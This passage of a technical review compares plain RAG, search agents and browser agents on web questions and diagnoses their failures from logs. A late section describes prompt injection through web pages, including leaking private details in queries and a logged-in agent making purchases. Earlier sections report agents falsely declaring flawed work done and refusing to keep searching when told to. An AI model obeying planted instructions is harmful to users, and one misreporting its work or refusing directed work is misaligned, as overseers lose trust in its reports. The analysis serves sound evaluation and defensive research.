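The models did worse with plain RAG than with no search. With the Google results in its prompt, GPT-4o responded that it had found no answer to 107 of the 111 questions. This was a reasonable response, because Song and colleagues chose questions that a simple Google search does not answer. That choice explains the near-zero scores, which don't show how plain RAG does on ordinary questions.

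In early 2025, browser control gave no advantage on text questions. The browser agent Operator answered 34% of them, while OpenAI Deep Research answered 61%. Song and colleagues tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and it answered 77%. It answered only nine more of the 56 questions than Deep Research, and the two products differ in model, training and date as well as in tools.

ChatGPT Agent answered 30 of the 55 multimodal questions and Deep Research answered six, a gap too large to be due to chance. But Song and colleagues had removed 13 questions that text-based agents could answer, so Deep Research's low score is partly a result of how the questions were chosen. For one of the removed questions, about a game trailer, Deep Research found the answer in a forum comment after correctly working out that "Dude" meant the player.

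ChatGPT Agent was also slower. Its correct answers averaged 9 minutes 16 seconds, twice as long as Deep Research's, and its wrong ones over 16 minutes. It had up to 45 minutes per question, while the other browser agents had 15. But 71% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 37% for Deep Research. The BearCubs leaderboard lists no newer system, so these scores predate the strong models of late 2026.

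### Searching through a screen

Changing a model's tools while keeping the model the same shows what the browser contributes more clearly than comparing products, which differ in many other ways. ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) includes one such test of UI-TARS-2, a model trained to operate computers from screenshots. On BrowseComp, the model scored 7.0% when it could only click, type and scroll, and 29.6% when it could also use what the report calls SDK functions, which include terminal commands and calls to external services. On the Chinese version of the test, it scored 32.1% without these functions and 50.5% with them.

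Difficulty operating a browser is unlikely to explain the 7.0%, because the same model completed 88.2% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 realistic tasks on 136 websites. BrowseComp differs in that an agent may have to try dozens of searches before it finds a promising candidate. Each search takes several actions through a screen, so an agent that can call tools directly can spend more of its steps on new queries.

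The functions added in the experiment included a terminal as well as external services, so a search tool may not account for the whole gain. The experiment also added text tools to a browser agent without testing the text tools alone, so it doesn't show whether screen control contributed anything to the 29.6%.

Later developers have made the same choice. The MAI-UI Team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent from Alibaba that operates phones, desktops and websites. When it needs outside information, it can call a separate search system instead of navigating slowly through a browser, then return to the screen. In its search setting, the agent scored 64.1% on BrowseComp. The score doesn't measure how well the agent would have done by clicking, but its developers evidently saw text search as the better way to find information, even for a model that is good at using screens.

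### Condensing what the browser returns

A developer can also keep the browser and change what the model receives from it. Li and colleagues, who drew the distinction between static and dynamic information, give their NestBrowse agent four tools. Search and visit cover static information, and click and fill (which types text into forms) cover dynamic information. Li and colleagues leave out scrolling and searching within a page, which only control how much of a page the model reads at a time.

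The main agent does not read whole pages. When it visits a page or clicks through to one, it states a goal, and an inner loop then does the reading:

1. A program splits the page's text into segments.
2. The model reads one segment and copies out anything relevant to the goal.
3. It adds this to a temporary workspace and moves on to the next segment.
4. After the last segment, only the workspace goes back to the main agent.

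On the museum's page, the goal might be "Sunday opening time in March". The first reading would have to return the month menu and its identifier, because the main agent could not operate the menu without the identifier. Li and colleagues therefore check that the inner loop preserves both the relevant facts and the parts of a page that later actions need.

They tested the two changes, fewer tools and condensed pages, separately and together. All four versions used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. GAIA here refers to the 103 text-only questions, and XBench is a set of hard search questions in Chinese.

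| Browser design | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tools, whole pages | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Four tools, whole pages | 55.3 | 40.0 |
| Standard tools, condensed pages | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Four tools, condensed pages | 73.8 | 71.0 |

Condensing the pages helped more than simplifying the tools, and the two changes together added 27 points on GAIA and 31 on XBench. Every version used the same model and gave it a browser, so a poor result for a browser agent may reflect how its scaffold presents pages.

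The reason is probably that the context grows with each page. On a sample of BrowseComp questions, NestBrowse had read more than 128,000 tokens of page text, the limit of its context, after about 20 tool calls. About 85% of the questions were still unfinished at that point, but the main agent could continue because it kept only the extracts.

Accuracy also depends on which model does the reading. With a trained 30-billion-parameter model as the main agent, accuracy on 100 BrowseComp questions was 24% when a 4-billion-parameter model did the reading and 35% when the 30-billion-parameter model did it. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the reader raised accuracy only to 36%.

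All of these versions had a browser, so the ablation cannot measure what click and fill add to search and visit. The closest comparison is between NestBrowse and WebSailor-V2, a search-and-visit agent of the same size. Li and colleagues took NestBrowse's training questions from the WebSailor-V2 project.

| Agent, 30 billion parameters | Tools | BrowseComp | Chinese BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
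| WebSailor-V2 | Search and visit | 24.4 | 28.3 | 66.0 |
| NestBrowse | Search, visit, click and fill | 31.6 | 42.6 | 75.7 |

NestBrowse leads by 7 to 14 points. Some of that lead may come from its reading loop or training trajectories instead of its two extra tools. Clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because most BrowseComp answers are facts that a person could read on some page without filling in a form.

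One GAIA question required a calculation, so NestBrowse used an online calculator. A search-and-visit agent with a code tool could have done the calculation more directly, but a browser agent can use whatever tools websites offer without a developer having to connect each one.

### A browser agent on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a useful test of browsing as a way to search and read, because almost everything in its articles is visible without using forms or menus. In *BROWSERAGENT*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a browser agent to answer questions from a local copy of Wikipedia. The agent receives each page as an accessibility tree and can click, type, scroll and switch tabs. After each step, it writes down any useful conclusion, which stays in its memory after the page is gone.

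The comparison includes plain RAG, iterative RAG and Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to query a search engine. All use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The average also covers three other question sets.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
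| Iterative RAG | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 18.4 |
| Search-R1 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| Browser agent, before training | 13.8 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Browser agent, after training | 45.8 | 49.8 | 16.4 | 40.7 |

The untrained browser agent was about half as accurate as plain RAG, while the trained one beat Search-R1 by six points on average. Most of the trained agent's advantage came from chained questions. On Natural Questions, which is mainly single-hop, it scored 38.8% and Search-R1 39.3%.

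The difference in results may come more from the training than from the browser. Yu and colleagues trained their agent on 5,300 trajectories from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, while Search-R1 learned from its own attempts. A search agent trained on GPT-4.1's trajectories would have been a better control.

The browser agent also scored higher when it was allowed more steps. In tests on up to 1,000 questions per set, a version from after the first stage of training averaged 34.2% with a limit of six steps, about the same as Search-R1, and 39.2% with a limit of 30. Without its written conclusions, it scored only 34.8% with the 30-step limit, so the extra steps helped mainly when the agent had a record of what it had found.

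The result shows that a small model can learn to search and read well through a browser. It provides no evidence that the browser was necessary, because a visit tool could have returned the same articles as text.

### Four interfaces to the same shops

The most direct comparison of interfaces comes from online shopping. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four simulated shops with 4,421 real product offers between them. They gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor, finding compact keyboards that suit remote work on a laptop, or buying a given product. Each task ran through four interfaces, with the same four models behind each:

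- The browser agent saw the shops' pages as accessibility trees and used their search boxes, links and forms.
- The "RAG" agent searched a single index of text from all four shops and never opened their websites.
- The MCP agent called functions that each shop defined in its own way. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.
- The NLWeb agent sent each shop a question in ordinary language and received structured data in a common format.

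The "RAG" agent usually sends two to six queries per task and refines them as it goes, so it is a search-only agent. It uses ready-made functions to add products to a basket and pay for them.

F1 in the table runs from 0 to 1, and is higher when an agent finds more of the right products and includes fewer wrong ones. The completion rate counts only perfect results. The last column is the cost divided by the completion rate.

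| Interface | F1 | Completion rate | Tokens per task | Time | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.67 | 57% | 241,000 | 291 s | $0.52 | $0.91 |
| Search index ("RAG") | 0.77 | 68% | 47,000 | 50 s | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 140,000 | 62 s | $0.27 | $0.44 |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,000 | 53 s | $0.10 | $0.16 |

On average, the search agent was more accurate than the browser agent, used a fifth of the tokens and finished in about a sixth of the time. The browser agent needed 23 steps per task, many of them to find a search box, fill it in or move between shops. It read 241,000 tokens per task, or about 10,500 per step. The agents did not use prompt caching, which might have narrowed the difference in cost.

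The agents differed in retrieval as well as interface. The "RAG" search agent queried a dense index of all four shops at once, while the browser agent relied on each shop's own text search. The MCP and NLWeb agents had the same kind of dense search as the "RAG" agent, so all three may have had a better retriever than the browser agent. The experiments on fixed collections found that changing the retriever alone can change scores by 15 points, which is more than the gap here.

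The gap also depends on the task. The table gives average F1 scores across the four models.

| Task | Browser | Search index |
|---|---|---|
| Find a specified product | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Find products from a vague description | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Find the cheapest suitable offer | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Fill a basket or buy | 0.77 | 0.86 |

On vague requests, the browser and search agents were level on average. Looking through a shop's pages may help an agent learn what is on offer when it cannot yet write a precise query. The browser agent did better with Claude Sonnet 4 (0.60 against 0.41), but the search agent did better with GPT-5 (0.82 against 0.78). Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 typically queried the index only once or twice per task, which limited what they could find and made the "RAG" agent more like plain RAG.

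*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2026), the conference version of the study, reports results only for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5, the search agent completed 79% of tasks and the browser agent 69%. On vague requests, the search agent averaged 0.74 across the two models and the browser agent 0.70, so browsing had no advantage there with the newer models.

Two earlier comparisons they cite also found that browsing agents performed worse. *DeepShop* (2025) found a ten-point F1 advantage for RAG-based agents over browsing agents on live shopping sites, though with declines on more complex comparisons. *Beyond Browsing* (2025) found that agents calling programming interfaces succeeded 15% more often than browsing agents on WebArena when good interfaces were available.

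These are shopping tasks, and few of them involve a chain of facts as the lighthouse question does. The search agent also had a complete and current copy of every shop's pages. A real index would go out of date as prices changed, and some shops block programs that copy their pages. A browser agent doesn't need an index or a special interface from the shop, though a site may still try to block it.

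### Strong models in late 2026

The shopping study tested models from 2025, and browser control has since become much more reliable. The best recent evidence comes from office tasks, not question answering. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The model gets a short brief and some files to edit, sees only screenshots and acts only through the browser. A program then checks the saved files item by item.

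GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using a browser. When they did the same tasks by writing code instead, the top models scored two to three points higher. The difference in cost was much larger. An attempt with GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code, and an attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, Terra cost about 80% less with code than in the browser.

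Several of the models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misread values accounted for between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined. An agent answering a factual question can likewise operate the museum's menu perfectly and still misread 11:00 as 10:00.

The models seldom reported such errors. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model said the work was done and mentioned no limits. Retrying would not have fixed many of these mistakes. For four models, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt. The retry formula's assumption that tries are independent also fails here.

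Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, isolated the effect of the interface more strictly. For each task, they built software with two interfaces, one with on-screen buttons and one that accepts the same operations as text commands, and tested both with the same model. Their tasks are even further from web questions, since they involve finding a way through a simulated building or marking objects in a 3D scan or a video.

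| Task | Text commands | Screen control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate from written directions | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Navigate by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Mark part of a 3D scene | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Mark objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

With recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash, the two interfaces scored within four points of each other, and each scored higher on two tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite a 2026 comparison by the company NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through programming interfaces. They expect the two interfaces to reach the same accuracy as models improve, though one may remain more efficient.

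These results make it less likely that a strong model would lose many points on web questions just because it has to click. They don't show that it would match a search-and-visit agent, because the agents in both studies already had the material available, while a multi-step web question may require dozens of searches to find it.

### What only a browser can reach

The case for using a browser on factual questions therefore depends on information that text tools cannot get. But a fact that they cannot get in one form may be available to them in another.

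| Where the information is | Example | How a text tool might still get it |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a form or menu | The Tarnmouth museum's opening times | A web address that already includes the choice, or another page with the same fact |
| Behind filters on a database | Figures that appear only for a chosen year and region | A file to download, or a programming interface |
| In content that scripts load | A list that grows as the reader scrolls | A visit tool that runs the page's scripts before extracting the text |
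| In the output of a tool on the page | A distance on a map | A connection to a mapping service |
| In an image | A chart, or a spreadsheet that the page draws as a picture | A written description elsewhere |
| In a video, virtual tour or game | A detail in a trailer | A comment from someone who saw it |

Some visit tools load the page in a browser before converting it to text. They can often read content that scripts load automatically, but they cannot select an option in a form. An agent that sees only the accessibility tree can click on any element but can still miss a number in a chart. The information a system can reach depends on whether it can run scripts, interact with the page and see images, and readers cannot tell from a label such as "browser agent" whether it can do all three.

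None of these studies measured how often people's ordinary questions need a browser, but three of the question sets give partial answers. AssistantBench, a set of online errands, is the closest to everyday use. In its error analysis, 38.5% of the search agents' retrieval failures concerned information that a web tool such as a map could have supplied. Retrieval failures made up 80% of the agents' errors, so about 31% of all errors were of this kind. The analysis covers only 33 tasks, and a connection to a mapping service might have solved some of them without a browser.

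Some questions that seem to need a browser can be answered from text. In BearCubs, Song and colleagues removed 13 multimodal questions that had text workarounds and kept 55. If those 68 were all the candidates, 19% of the questions written to require video, images or interaction could be answered from text.

The search agent MaxSail answered 86.9% of BrowseComp questions, so at most about 13% of them can strictly require a browser, unless leaked answers account for some of MaxSail's score. The true share is probably lower, because agents also fail on questions whose answers are in plain text.

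If only a minority of questions need a browser, an agent can try text tools first and open a browser when they fail. At the shopping study's average costs, sending every task to the browser agent costs $0.52 per task. Trying the search agent first and passing 30% of tasks to the browser agent costs $0.10 + 0.3 × $0.52, or about $0.26 per task.

The saving from opening a browser only when a text agent fails depends on whether the agent's output shows that it has failed. On the 111 BearCubs questions, OpenAI Deep Research gave 69 wrong answers and gave no definite answer only twice. A rule that opened the browser only when Deep Research gave no definite answer would have sent those two questions to the browser and left all 69 wrong answers in place.

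## What logs show about how each system fails

A system can answer wrongly because it never found the evidence or because it misused evidence it had. More searching helps only in the first case. The wrong answers may look alike, so researchers tell the two failures apart by reading logs of the system's steps or by designing tests that score each stage separately.

### Tests that score each stage

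*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a set of 200 questions that contain no hints about the route to the answer. Most multi-hop questions contain such hints. For example, "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane ..." includes every link in the chain, while the WebDetective question is only who Kane Cornes's father is. BrowseComp questions contain a different kind of hint, a list of details that together fit only the answer. The lighthouse question lists its links in order, so in this respect it is easier than WebDetective's questions.

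To build each question, Song and colleagues took a fact that connects two Wikipedia pages, removed the direct link and found the shortest remaining path between the pages. They masked names in a private copy of Wikipedia so that an agent could discover each page on the path only from the one before. They kept a question only if a strong model could answer it with all the evidence but not with any piece missing. Two people then reviewed about 450 candidates and kept 200.

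An agent counts as having sufficient evidence if, for every hop, it either visited the page with the fact or could supply the fact from memory when asked directly. It also counts if a model judge can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. One score measures how well the agent answers when its evidence is sufficient, and another measures how well it declines when it isn't. Both run from 0 to 100 and penalise errors in either direction, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. The table shows five of the 25 models, all from 2025. The models ran in a ReAct loop with up to 40 tool calls.

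| Model | Sufficient evidence | Correct answers | Use of evidence | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 49.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 49.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 56.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | 21.5% | 24.2 | 6.6 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 13.5% | 19.5 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-235B had enough evidence nearly as often as Grok-4 but gave fewer than half as many correct answers, so a better search engine would help it little.

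Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, reached a different result with 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real people and companies. Models cannot know these events from training. A language model acts as the search engine, working from a fixed list of facts for each question. A query for a single fact on the list returns four snippets, one of which states the fact, while a query for several things at once returns four snippets of noise. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model being tested received all the facts, when it searched with advice on writing queries, and when it searched without advice.

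| Model | Facts supplied | Search with advice | Search without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0 | 27.2 | 18.4 |
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4 | 19.1 | 7.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 31.8 |

Here the models combined facts well but were bad at finding them. This differs from WebDetective partly because a clean list of facts is easier to use than the same facts scattered through a long trajectory. The simulated search engine is also stricter than a real one, which often returns something useful for an overloaded query. Plain RAG sends the whole question as its query, so the simulator's rules would nearly always return noise, and the test cannot measure how well plain RAG works.

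*AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) uses a third design, in which a user's agent cannot search for itself and must question "content agents", each in charge of one of 100 websites. For each wrong answer to the benchmark's 53 factual questions, a model judge decides whether the evidence returned could plausibly support the mistake. If it could, the error counts against the content agents, and otherwise against the user's agent. By this rule, the user's agent was at fault in 16 of Gemini 3 Flash's 17 wrong answers and 24 of GPT-5-mini's 35.

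In one of Gemini's errors, the question was what plays the role of the Form of the Good in Plato's analogy of the sun. The reference answer was "light", and both of the returned sources mentioned light, but the agent answered "the Sun". But under the rule, an error is also attributed to the user's agent when it queries the wrong website and gets nothing relevant, so these counts don't show that most errors were reading errors.

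### How often the evidence is missing

Two larger studies of agents' logs, both from August 2026, seem to disagree. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same search and visit tools. People had already labelled which documents contain each answer, so a program could check whether an agent's searches had returned one. For five of the six models, the searches had returned none of these documents in 52% to 64% of failures. On 200 BrowseComp questions on the live web, where a model judge did the labelling, the evidence was incomplete in 68% to 88% of failures.

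*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed runs by eight open models on five question sets. A language model suggested where each run went wrong, and one of four researchers checked the suggestion and chose a single root cause. They attributed only 22.8% of failures to the agent never looking for the evidence it needed. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, such as settling on one too early. Another 19.1% of failures came from accepting a candidate that broke one of the question's conditions.

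The two studies disagree mostly because they count failures differently. If an agent settles on the wrong town and never searches for the right one, Liu and colleagues record missing evidence, while Liang and colleagues record a mishandled candidate. Liang and colleagues also kept only failures whose cause was visible in the log, which probably excludes many runs that never got close to the answer. In their data, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25% of failures. In both studies, most failed runs probably lacked the evidence, often because of an earlier mistake in reasoning.

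On 366 questions, some of Liu and colleagues' agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others didn't. The agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others were right 2.2% of the time.

### Plain RAG

A plain RAG log contains only the question, the passages and the answer. Suppose the system answers the lighthouse question with "10:30 a.m." Searching the five passages for "Tarnmouth" finds nothing, which shows that the second hop is missing. "10:30" appears in the third passage, which is about a museum in another town. The model took its answer from there because the passage matched most of the question's words.

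The model's reading ability is less often the problem. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the labelled evidence for each BrowseComp-Plus question in a single prompt, with no search, which is in effect plain RAG with a perfect retriever. GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, but failed on the rest even with the evidence in the prompt.

A model with partial evidence may still answer confidently. WebDetective's published scores imply that GPT-5 lacked sufficient evidence for 42 questions, attempted 40 of them and got 13 right. GPT-5 was running as an agent, but a model reading one set of passages must also choose whether to answer. A model can also decline, as GPT-4o did on nearly every BearCubs question when it had only Google's snippets.

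### Search-and-visit agents

Many searches fail because of how the agent words them. *QREF* (2026) labelled 1,992 batches of queries from the search agent WebSailor for three kinds of fault, including vague queries and sets of near-duplicates. It found at least one fault in 47% of batches, and 86% of runs contained a faulty batch. Other queries never reach the search engine. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 11.3% of Tongyi DeepResearch's search calls failed because the model wrote them in a format that the scaffold rejected. Logs record these failures as tool errors, but the fault lies in how the model and scaffold were combined.

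In the parallel-world study, a search can reveal at most one fact, so early stopping is easy to detect. On questions with 11 or more facts, Qwen3-32B averaged 1.9 searches, so it almost always answered without most of the evidence. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that looked for a link between a gene and a brain condition, saw no match on the first page of results, and concluded that no evidence of a link existed. Song and colleagues saw agents give up after a few failed searches and refuse to continue even when told to.

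Other agents search too much. In Liu and colleagues' runs, 78% to 94% of searches brought no new evidence, and failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones. Few of these searches were near-copies of the previous query (5.0% for the weakest model and at most 1.5% for the others). *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which analyses more than 14 million real search requests from agents, classifies about a third of moves in fact-seeking sessions as repetition. The two studies define repetition differently and cover different agents, so a developer should measure the rate directly.

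A model can stick with a wrong candidate despite contrary evidence. One question in Liu and colleagues' study asked for the bird of a US state, which it described through several clues, including that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the place could be foreign. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues and answered "Himalayan monal". The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

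On the lighthouse question, suppose a snippet mentions that Edda Marlow worked in Harrowick, and the agent assumes she was born there. At step 4 it opens her biography, and the observation reads "Born in Tarnmouth". At step 5 it still searches for "Harrowick maritime museum Sunday hours". The failure is visible in the step 5 query because the agent already had the correct town.

Long trajectories also cause agents to lose facts they have found. Song and colleagues saw agents search again for people they had already identified. Long trajectories can also overflow an agent's context. This was the main reason Tongyi DeepResearch gave no final answer to 38% of questions in Liu and colleagues' tests. Search snippets filled 66% to 85% of the six agents' contexts, while opened documents filled only 2% to 16%, so opening fewer pages would save little space.

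### Browser agents

Missed clicks caused about a fifth of browser agents' errors on AssistantBench in 2024, but several of the best models now lose no points to them in office software. Agents can still click the wrong button if a page mislabels its buttons. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, describes a test page where two buttons have misleading ARIA labels, which are names in the page's code that screen readers use. The accessibility tree takes its names from these labels, so an agent that sees only the tree can't tell that the visible text is different. Zecchini also warns that such results date quickly, since an agent may pass a task that it failed a few months earlier.

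A simple test for loops flags three nearly identical actions in a row. *iOSWorld* (2026), a study of phone agents, found that this test worked for an open Qwen3.5 model, which once made 38 identical swipes, but also flagged harmless repeated scrolling by stronger models. A better test would flag repeated actions only if the screen had not changed.

Websites may block an agent. *ClawBench* (2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks across 144 live services and reports that anti-bot and verification systems frequently stopped the models. Its tasks involve submitting information, such as making a booking, so blocking may be less common when an agent only reads pages. Search-and-visit agents can also be blocked, but they may find the same fact on another page.

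Misread values are harder to notice because the rest of the log looks normal. Misreading caused many of the lost points in the office tests by Artificial Analysis. Two of the 52 tasks, both of which required following a drawn line, accounted for most of the points that the leading models lost. An ordinary timetable should be easier to read, but an agent could still misread it. On the lighthouse question, the log might show the agent selecting March and a screenshot with "Sunday 11:00–16:00", followed by the answer "10 a.m." A reviewer would find the error only by comparing the answer with the saved screenshot.

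The agent's own report is poor evidence that it succeeded, since models in the same tests usually reported imperfect work as done. On the lighthouse question, the report would be false if the agent wrote "I checked the March timetable" but the log contained no action that selects March.

### From symptom to remedy

The table illustrates each kind of failure with the lighthouse question. The first three rows cover plain RAG, the next six cover search-and-visit agents, and the last five cover browser agents, although some failures occur in more than one system.

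| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Check | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages mention Marlow but not Tarnmouth | One search cannot follow the chain | Look for each linking fact in the passages | Search again using the fact already found |
| The time comes from another town's museum | A passage shares the question's words | Find the passage containing the answer and read its subject | Re-ranking, or a required quotation |
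| An answer appears, but no passage gives the birthplace | The model guessed from partial evidence | Match every hop to a passage | A rule for abstaining |
| A query asks for the designer, town and hours together | The agent did not break up the question | Count the facts each query seeks | One fact per query |
| The run ends after one empty results page | The agent took no result as proof of absence | Compare the searches made with the hops needed | A list of hops to complete before answering |
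| "Tarnmouth museum hours" follows "hours Tarnmouth museum" | The agent has no record of failed searches | Compare each query with earlier ones | A list of queries already tried |
| Queries still say "Harrowick" after the biography says "Tarnmouth" | Fixation on a wrong candidate | Find the first observation that contradicts the candidate | Verification against every condition |
| At step 25, the agent looks up Marlow's birthplace again | A fact was lost in a long context | Search earlier observations for the fact | Written notes or condensed pages |
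| The last entry is a search or a context error | The run exhausted its budget | Read the last entry and the token count | Shorter results and an earlier stop |
| After the click, the menu says "February" | The click missed its target | Compare the action with the next observation | Selection by element identifier |
| The agent clicks the menu three times and nothing changes | A loop | Compare actions and screens together | A forced change of action |
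| The page says "Verify you are human" | The site blocks automated visitors | Read the page title and any error code | Another source, or help from the user |
| The screen says 11:00 and the answer says 10:00 | A misread value | Reread the saved screenshot | Reading the value from the page's text |
| The report mentions March, but no action selects it | A false report of completion | Match each claim to an action | A check of the final page |

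A program can do some of this checking if the necessary steps are known in advance. For questions that combine text and images, *MC-SEARCH* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of necessary steps for which the agent retrieved the right evidence, and the gap between the number of steps it took and the number needed.

Diagnosis without that information is much less reliable. Liang and colleagues' best automatic auditor, built on GPT-5.5, identified the root cause in 55% of cases and the exact step where the run went wrong in 45%. Developers who rely on such a tool should still read a sample of logs by hand.

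### What the remedies gain and cost

Re-ranking helps when the right passage is among the candidates but too far down the list. When McCleary and Ghawaly switched to combined search with a re-ranker, scores rose by about 18 points for a weak model and one for a strong model. The re-ranker is a second model that has to score 100 passages at every search. Re-ranking would not help plain RAG on the lighthouse question, because the query does not include Tarnmouth.

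Better queries are a cheaper way to improve an agent's accuracy. In the parallel-world study, advising Qwen3-32B to ask for one fact at a time raised its accuracy by nine points and its average number of searches from 1.9 to 2.6. At one cent per search, the added searches would cost about seven cents per extra correct answer. The simulated search engine gave better results for exactly this kind of query, so the gain on the real web may be smaller.

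Verification can find errors that the agent missed. Liang and colleagues had their auditor diagnose failed runs by Kimi K2.6 on 335 questions about recent events. The agent then resumed from the faulty step with repair instructions. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1%. Rerunning the failed questions without a diagnosis raised it to 40.0%, so the diagnosis fixed 17 more questions than a plain retry. Each diagnosis requires three separate readings of the trajectory, or about 195,000 input tokens for a run of average length in their collection, plus further calls to settle on a diagnosis and write the repair.

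Both results are also optimistic because the experiment used the reference answers to decide which runs to repair. A deployed system would have to audit correct runs as well and might make some of them incorrect.

Condensing the context reduces the clutter in which facts get lost. NestBrowse condenses each page. In EvidenceLoop, Song and colleagues tested a memory that numbers each piece of evidence, passes short summaries between rounds and lets the agent retrieve the full text when needed. The agent's search score on WebDetective was 71.5% with this memory and 63.0% without it. Its score for using evidence hardly changed (25.0 against 24.4), so the memory helped mainly with finding facts.

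The full EvidenceLoop system, which also verifies answers, raised the same model's accuracy from 20.5% to 28.5%. Its standard set-up runs three agents in parallel for up to three rounds and stops as soon as an answer passes verification. A hard question can therefore require nine agent runs, plus the calls that summarise and verify.

Declining to answer reduces wrong answers but can also lose right ones. Scores on WebDetective's 200 questions imply that GPT-5 declined three and Grok-4 about 49. Each answered 101 correctly, so GPT-5 gave about 96 wrong answers and Grok-4 about 50. But Grok-4 had enough evidence to answer about 30 of the questions it declined. If it had answered those as accurately as it answered others with enough evidence, it would have got about 21 more right.

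This comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one model abstain more often. EvidenceLoop is closer to such a test because it tells the agent to refuse when verification is incomplete. Its refusal score was 18.0, compared with 18.8 for the same model in an ordinary ReAct loop. How well an abstention rule works therefore depends on how accurately the agent detects incomplete verification.

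### Instructions planted in web pages

Web pages can also contain text written to misdirect a system by posing as instructions from the user, an attack called prompt injection. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday tasks, some of which contain planted malicious instructions. Of 53,100 runs with 12 models, 15.7% failed at least one safety check, but this figure includes safety failures of every kind, not only prompt injection. The risk depends on what a system reads and what it can do. Plain RAG over a developer's own documents retrieves little hostile text, and following a malicious instruction could only make it give a bad answer. A search-and-visit agent reads pages that anyone may have written, and an instruction could change its later searches or make it send private details from the conversation in a query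 or web address. A browser agent could do the most harm, especially if it is logged in to the user's accounts, because it could also send a message, change a setting or buy something.

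## Audits of the benchmarks

A system can get a question right without researching it well, by finding the test's answers on the web, remembering the answer from training, or guessing. It can also be marked wrong because its browser crashed or the scoring program misread its reply. Audits of the benchmarks look for these cases, and some have found effects on scores larger than many of the measured gaps between kinds of system.

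### Leaked answers

Test questions and their answers often appear on public pages, such as dataset hosts, research papers and exam-preparation sites. An agent searching the live web may find them, which is a form of contamination.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a March 2026 correction of this kind. An improved detector found that a multi-agent version of the model had reached 11 of its BrowseComp answers in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent version, the detector flagged three answers that an earlier detector had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

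Each correction lowered the model's score by about three of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, far too few to explain a gap of several points between two systems. But Anthropic was already checking for leaks and blocking some pages, so the correction could be larger for a developer who does neither.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures leaks on six sets of medical questions. Many websites reprint medical exam questions. The paper distinguishes three levels of leak. In the mildest, a search returns links to a site that may host the test. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording but not the answer. In the most serious, the page contains both.

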